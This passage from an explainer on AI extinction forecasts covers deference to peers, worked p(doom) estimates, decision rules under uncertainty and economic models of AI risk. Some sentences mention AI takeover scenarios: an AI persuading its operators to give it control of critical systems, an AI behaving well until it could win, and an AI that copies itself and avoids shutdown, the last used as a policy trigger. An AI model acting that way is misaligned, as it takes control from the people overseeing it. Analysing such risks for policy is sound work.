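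Deferring to a crowd can also make the crowd's estimate less accurate. A reader's comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes unpublished simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn. Each person averages her own observation with the crowd's average so far. The more people defer to the crowd, the more slowly its average approaches the cow's true weight.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends that a forecaster keep two figures. The first is what she would believe "by my lights", say 80%, and the second is what she believes after taking her peers' views into account, say 60%. She should usually publish the 80%, so that others can pool it without counting their own views twice, and use the 60% herself.

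On superintelligence, a forecaster can reasonably compromise by giving her own analysis and the pooled view about equal weight. No track record shows that she is better than the other forecasters at this question, or that they are better than her. Their views also depend too much on each other to deserve the near-total deference that Lewis recommends.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument is right*. The full probability is:

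(risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a safety report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

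Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, and in the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, so the yield was fifteen megatons instead of the expected four to eight. An American particle collider operated for five years under a safety argument that treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom then noticed that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was still tiny, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high.

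With published physics, the chance of a flaw may be one in a thousand. With arguments about superintelligence, 20% would be generous. If the risk in that case is 5%, the allowance changes three forecasts like this:

| Forecast if the reasoning is sound | Forecast with the allowance |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 95% | 77% |

The allowance more than triples the lowest forecast, barely changes the middle one, and makes near-certainty of doom much harder to defend. As the bottom row shows, it can be a reason to worry less as well as more.

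Nobody can measure the 20% or the 5%, but independent arguments can reduce the allowance. If two independent arguments both support 0.4% and each has a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4%, and the forecast is about 0.6%. This calculation doesn't hold for two arguments that both assume the world changes slowly, because both would fail if that assumption were wrong.

### A worked estimate

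Suppose the forecaster wants the probability that superintelligence arrives by 2050 and AI then causes human extinction within fifty years. She gives each input a low, a central and a high value.

For arrival by 2050, her low value is 40%, roughly the chance of AGI by then implied by the median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Capability trends and Metaculus's much earlier date justify a high value of 90%, and she settles on 70%. She has already allowed for low interest rates in this estimate, so she doesn't adjust for them again.

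She starts from reference classes to estimate the chance of extinction once superintelligence exists. Her low value, 0.5%, is the geometric mean of Freitas-Groff's figures for how often species die out when a cleverer one appears. Her high value, 17%, is his figure based on the large animals that died out after humans arrived. Her central value is 3%.

She treats all the alignment evidence of 2026, good and bad, as one signal with a ratio of 1.3. The ratio could be as low as 0.8 if she is impressed by how companies and governments responded, or as high as 2 if she isn't. For the pooled view of informed people, she uses 3%, the experts' median in the 2022 tournament. Her low value is the superforecasters' 0.4%, and her high value is the 10% from AI Impacts' survey, which is somewhat too high because it also counts permanent disempowerment.

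The central calculation has four steps:

1. The ratio of 1.3 raises the starting estimate from 3% to 3.9%.
2. A 70% chance of arrival brings this down to 2.7%.
3. The average of 2.7% and the pooled view of 3% is 2.9%.
4. With a 20% chance that the method is wrong, and a 5% risk in that case, the result is 3.3%.

She averages in the third step because her own analysis and the experts' forecasts draw on much of the same evidence. Treating the two as independent would count the shared evidence twice.

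To find out which input matters most, she changes one at a time and leaves the others at their central values:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives by 2050 | 40% | 70% | 90% | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Starting estimate of extinction after arrival | 0.5% | 3% | 17% | 2.4% to 8.1% |
| Likelihood ratio of the alignment evidence | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.9% to 3.8% |
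| Pooled view of informed people | 0.4% | 3% | 10% | 2.2% to 6.1% |
| Risk if the method is wrong | 1% | 5% | 20% | 2.5% to 6.3% |

Setting all five inputs to their lowest values gives 0.4%, and setting them all to their highest gives 18%. All five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but two are probably correlated, because a person who prefers the low starting estimate will also tend to trust the superforecasters. Setting only those two to their lowest and highest values gives 1.3% and 10.9%, so she should report about 3%, with a range from 1% to 11%.

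The figure would be higher for existential catastrophe of any kind. Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of humanity's resources that such an AI would control are 16% to 26%, and he treats this share as an upper bound on existential risk. If she uses 10% for the starting estimate, the pooled view and the risk if the method is wrong, the same four steps give 9.5%.

Her forecast of extinction depends most on the starting estimate and least on the arrival date, for which she has by far the best data. The arrival date would matter more with a nearer deadline. In a forecast to 2036, the chance of arrival might be 10% or 60%, and that alone would change her estimate sixfold. In a forecast for the rest of the century, though, another year of benchmark results would hardly change her answer, and someone who thinks 3% is far too low or too high should first tell her which reference class they would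 have used.

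## Making decisions when no estimate can be trusted

If a forecaster arrives at 3%, with a range from 1% to 11%, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a minister should leave the figure out of speeches. They made their case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. When they reissued it in October 2026, they wrote in a new preface that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They object to governments restricting what people may do because of such forecasts, but not to people forecasting extinction as research or companies using the results for their own plans.

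### The case against p(doom) in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count past cases, calculate from a model of how the thing works, or ask people to trust her judgement.

Past cases work well for car insurance, where using a different set of accident records might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%. They work less well in politics, though Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, resembles other failed negotiations and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much further from anything on record. In their view, animal extinctions are no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The very wide range of priors that Zach Freitas-Groff got from his reference classes supports their objection.

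Scientists can model asteroid risk well because they have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. At best, that assumption gives an arrival date, but it doesn't help estimate whether people would keep control.

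The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants mostly explained their estimates with stories, such as an AI persuading its operators to give it control of critical systems, or accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to help its computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see no special knowledge in such reasoning that would make an expert's hunch better than anyone else's.

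A forecaster can also produce a respectable-looking figure without any evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) splits doom into four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start and, if they aren't, whether they go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct. A person who knows nothing and answers 50% to each gets a p(doom) of 19%.

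A forecaster's record is little help in judging how well she handles tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show that the other is better by Brier score. Under a logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

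This overstates the problem, because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. But nobody has a record that long on rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect forecasters to overestimate the risk, partly because of who chooses to work on AI and partly because of how forecasts are scored. The logarithmic scoring rule has no limit on the penalty for saying 0% and being wrong, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to give a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons why forecasters might aim too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a policy, but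 it's a poor way to estimate the risk.

A government has to justify a policy to the people it burdens, such as companies that build on open models, and they don't have to accept somebody's hunch as a reason. Even if forecasters became much more accurate, this objection would still apply as long as they couldn't show how they got their numbers.

Carissa Véliz worries about how forecasts affect the people who hear them. She told The Irish Times that panic over such forecasts raises the danger, because frightened people freeze, or hand power to those who don't deserve it in exchange for a promise of safety. She has also written that "the future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced". Her argument is a good reason to ask who gains power from an emergency measure, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Her claim that fear makes things worse is also an unquantified prediction.

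### Declining to estimate is still a choice

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader correctly replied beneath their essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can call it negligible or be confident that restrictions would increase it. A policy chosen to suit a range of estimates should also do some good if the risk is high.

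A decision also implies a probability, even if nobody states one. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Annual output per person is about $85,000, so a safety programme that cost 1% of one year's output would cost $850 per person. A government that accepts the $10 million figure but rejects the programme is acting as if the programme would cut each person's risk of death by less than $850 ÷ $10 million, or about 1 in 12,000.

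The minister may have had other reasons, such as doubting that the programme would work or thinking it unfair to whoever pays. The implied figure therefore doesn't measure what she believes or make anyone's p(doom) more trustworthy, but it does show what she would have to defend if someone asked.

Waiting is the same kind of choice. A government that delays a decision for a year accepts whatever AI companies do during that year, and it may lose some of its options. For instance, nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

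### Methods that need no single probability

Suppose a government can let AI development continue, slow it down or stop it. Superintelligence might be safe at any speed, safe only if developed slowly, or deadly at any speed. This table uses invented scores, where 0 is extinction, 40 is life without superintelligence and 100 is abundance soon.

| Policy | Safe at any speed | Safe only if slow | Deadly at any speed |
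|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Stop | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A forecaster who trusts her 3% estimate might split it into a 2% chance that superintelligence is safe only if developed slowly and a 1% chance that it is deadly at any speed. The expected scores are then 97 for continuing, 94 for slowing down and 40 for stopping, so she continues.

If she doesn't trust the 3%, she can keep her whole range, an approach philosophers and statisticians call **imprecise probabilities**. She calculates each policy's expected score for every probability in the range and judges the policy by its lowest score. At the 11% end, she might give a 7% chance to "safe only if slow" and 4% to "deadly at any speed". The expected scores are then 89 for continuing, 91 for slowing down and 40 for stopping, so she slows down. The choice depends on where the range ends, and someone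 whose range included a chance above 60% that superintelligence is deadly at any speed would stop.

**Minimax regret**, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It uses no probabilities. A policy's regret in each case is the gap between its score and the score of the best policy for that case. If superintelligence is safe only if slow, continuing scores 0 and slowing down scores 95, so continuing has a regret of 95.

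The simplest rule of all is to look only at each policy's worst possible score. The four methods compare like this:

| Method | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 3% | 97 | 94 | 40 | Continue |
| Lowest expected score, 1% to 11% | 89 | 91 | 40 | Slow down |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 95 | 40 | 60 | Slow down |
| Worst possible score | 0 | 0 | 40 | Stop |

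The worst-case rule is hard to defend here, since it would stop AI development even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. Minimax regret is more moderate, but adding an option that nobody would take can change which policy it selects. For example, it would reject a fourth policy that scores 20, 20 and 70, because that policy's largest regret is 80. But adding this policy raises the largest regret of slowing down to 70, so the method now selects stopping, whose largest regret is 60.

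The result also depends on valuing life without superintelligence at 40. If that value were above 50, minimax regret would choose stopping over slowing down even without a fourth policy. Someone who decides without probabilities still has to judge how good ordinary life is compared with abundance, and people disagree about that as well.

In **robust decision making**, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at the American research institute RAND, analysts start with a policy and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails, change the policy to cope with those conditions, and test it again. Decision makers consider probabilities only at the end, when they judge whether the remaining dangerous conditions are likely enough to worry about.

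In the invented table, slowing down does worse than stopping if the chance that superintelligence is deadly at any speed is above 58%. It does worse than continuing if "safe only if slow" is less than a nineteenth as likely as "safe at any speed", but by at most 5 points. An analyst would accept that small loss and try to reduce the larger one from not stopping, perhaps by adding a commitment to stop if certain evidence appears. Harford asks whether swapping p(doom) estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or a good way to avoid them. This method at least starts one, because people who disagree about p(doom) can still usefully argue about which evidence should trigger a stop.

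This approach still depends on judgement. Somebody chooses which futures to simulate, and a policy can look robust because nobody thought of the future in which it fails.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth

Economists have tried to derive scores like the 40 in the table from how people value money and life. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He considered an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone.

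The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which is the quantity *γ* in the formula for interest rates. If it loses value quickly, people who are already comfortable would gain little from consuming more and could lose their lives. But Jones found that much bigger risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. For example, if AI would double everyone's remaining years, a person who cared only about her expected years of life would accept any risk of immediate extinction up to 50%.

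Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, people stay in charge, there is no risk from AI, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the AI turns out to be misaligned and kills everyone at once. They assume that growth this fast is impossible while slow human decisions hold it back, so there is no option with both human control and explosive growth. A planner who wants the best for everyone discounts the future by 3% a year and values consumption *C* by this formula:

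value = (*C*^(1 − *γ*) − 1) / (1 − *γ*)

When *γ* is 1.5, which they consider realistic, the value cannot exceed 2, however rich people become, and the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*, which has no upper limit, and the planner accepts a risk of 45%.

The 0.28% depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. *C* is a multiple of the minimum that a person needs to survive, and the published thresholds follow if consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people already have 99.5% of the highest value the formula allows, so unlimited wealth would add almost nothing. A multiple of 50 is easier to believe, and putting it into the same formula gives very different results:

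| *γ* | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With a multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

A forecaster who puts the risk at 3% would reject the gamble under the published baseline and accept it under the recalculated one. Better evidence about AI would not help her choose between the baselines, because they differ in the value placed on being rich.

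The discount rate matters too. Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date counts for 0.28% of the total, so this is the same trade in another form. A planner who didn't discount the future would never accept it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks what safety is worth. His starting case is a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. He values the remaining life of an average American at 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations.

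On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%. By his equation, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he adds that there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

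Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% and the other assumptions widely. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. The possibility that money could do little deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about p(doom). If spending were a fifth as effective as in his starting case, the best share would be zero even with a 1% risk. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes, and that number is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

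### Do 2% and 17% call for the same policy?

A reader of Hanania's newsletter argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case people should try to make the chance hundreds or thousands of times smaller. If that is right, much forecasting effort is wasted.

A yes-or-no decision has a break-even probability, and two forecasts lead to the same choice when they fall on the same side of it. Suppose better security at AI laboratories would halve the danger but lose a quarter of a point on the scale of the invented table. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.5%, so forecasts of 2% and 17% both justify it. Stopping for ever would lose 60 points and is better than continuing only if the risk is above 60%, so neither forecast justifies it. If slowing down would halve the danger but lose 5 points, the break-even risk is 9.5%, so slowing down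 is justified at 17% but not at 2%.

The claim also holds in some of Growiec and Prettner's results. With a threshold of 0.28%, both people would refuse to build the AI, and with a threshold of 45% both would build it. With the recalculated threshold of 9%, they would disagree.

Two people who put the risk from AI at 2% and 17% may agree that more should be spent on reducing it but disagree about how much. Jones calculates that the best share of GDP to spend is 23.2% if the risk is 2%, and putting 17% into his equation gives about 45%. Both shares are so far above what anyone spends now that the two people could campaign together for years before they disagreed. They would disagree much sooner about a policy that carries its own danger. If enforcing a worldwide ban removed all the risk from AI but brought a 5% chance of an equally deadly war, the total risk would fall from 17% to 5% by one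 person's estimate and rise from 2% to 5% by the other's.

A government can choose among cheap precautions without waiting for forecasters to agree. But it needs a better estimate to decide on intermediate measures, such as a slowdown of several years, which people were arguing about in the autumn of 2026.

### Reversible steps and the value of waiting

A government can sometimes avoid the middle decisions by taking a smaller step that it can undo. A developer can withdraw a model that customers can use only through its servers, and a licence can expire unless regulators renew it. Jones cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible.

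How long to wait depends on what people would learn by waiting. Suppose a year's wait lowers the score by 1 point but shows for certain which column of the table is true. The forecaster at 3% can then choose the best policy for that column, which gives her an expected score of 98.3 (99.3 minus the point for waiting), compared with 97 if she continues at once. At the 11% end of her range, waiting raises her best expected score from 91 to 96. If she would learn nothing in that year, waiting only loses her the point. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win should expect to learn little from another year of good test results, and needs a different reason to wait, such as time to develop a new theory of alignment.

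*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who has to make promises before knowing how productive safety research is. The regulator promises to keep the chance of losing control of AI below about 1% a month, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival doesn't catch up. The model covers the period from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe.

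To keep the first promise, safety research has to make the final system 57 times less dangerous than it would be without protection. This would take 17.2 of the laboratory's 30 months if all its computing power went into safety research and that research were as productive as assumed. Both promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

One plan that can keep both is to do the safety research first, then repeat the full-speed schedule with the larger supply of chips built up by then. If the plan is designed for the lowest safety-research productivity at which it works, it leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator knew that productivity was as high as assumed, it could use a less cautious version in which they would lose 4.1%. Most of the loss in the cautious version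 is therefore due to uncertainty about productivity, which makes research into how well safety research works unusually valuable.

Gan's model also shows why slowing down isn't automatically safer. Some of the danger comes from each advance in capability, and a slower schedule doesn't reduce it. The rest comes from having a powerful system in use, and a slower schedule prolongs that use by months. Delay helps only if people use the time to make systems safer, so a pause in which all the chips are used to serve customers would gain very little.

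A monthly limit on risk is also hard to apply, because outside assessors would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe every month, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can do. Even if they could, a steady risk of 1% a month adds up to 11% in a year. An early-warning threshold avoids the need for such estimates by using something people can observe. A government could commit in advance to act if an outside tester finds that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down, or if AI is speeding up AI research by a stated factor. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of milestones like these, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

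The threshold has to leave time to respond. If a government needs a year to pass a law and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will grow eightfold before the law takes effect. The government should therefore set the threshold at an eighth of the level it considers dangerous. It will then sometimes act on a false alarm, and whether that is acceptable depends on how easily it can undo the response.
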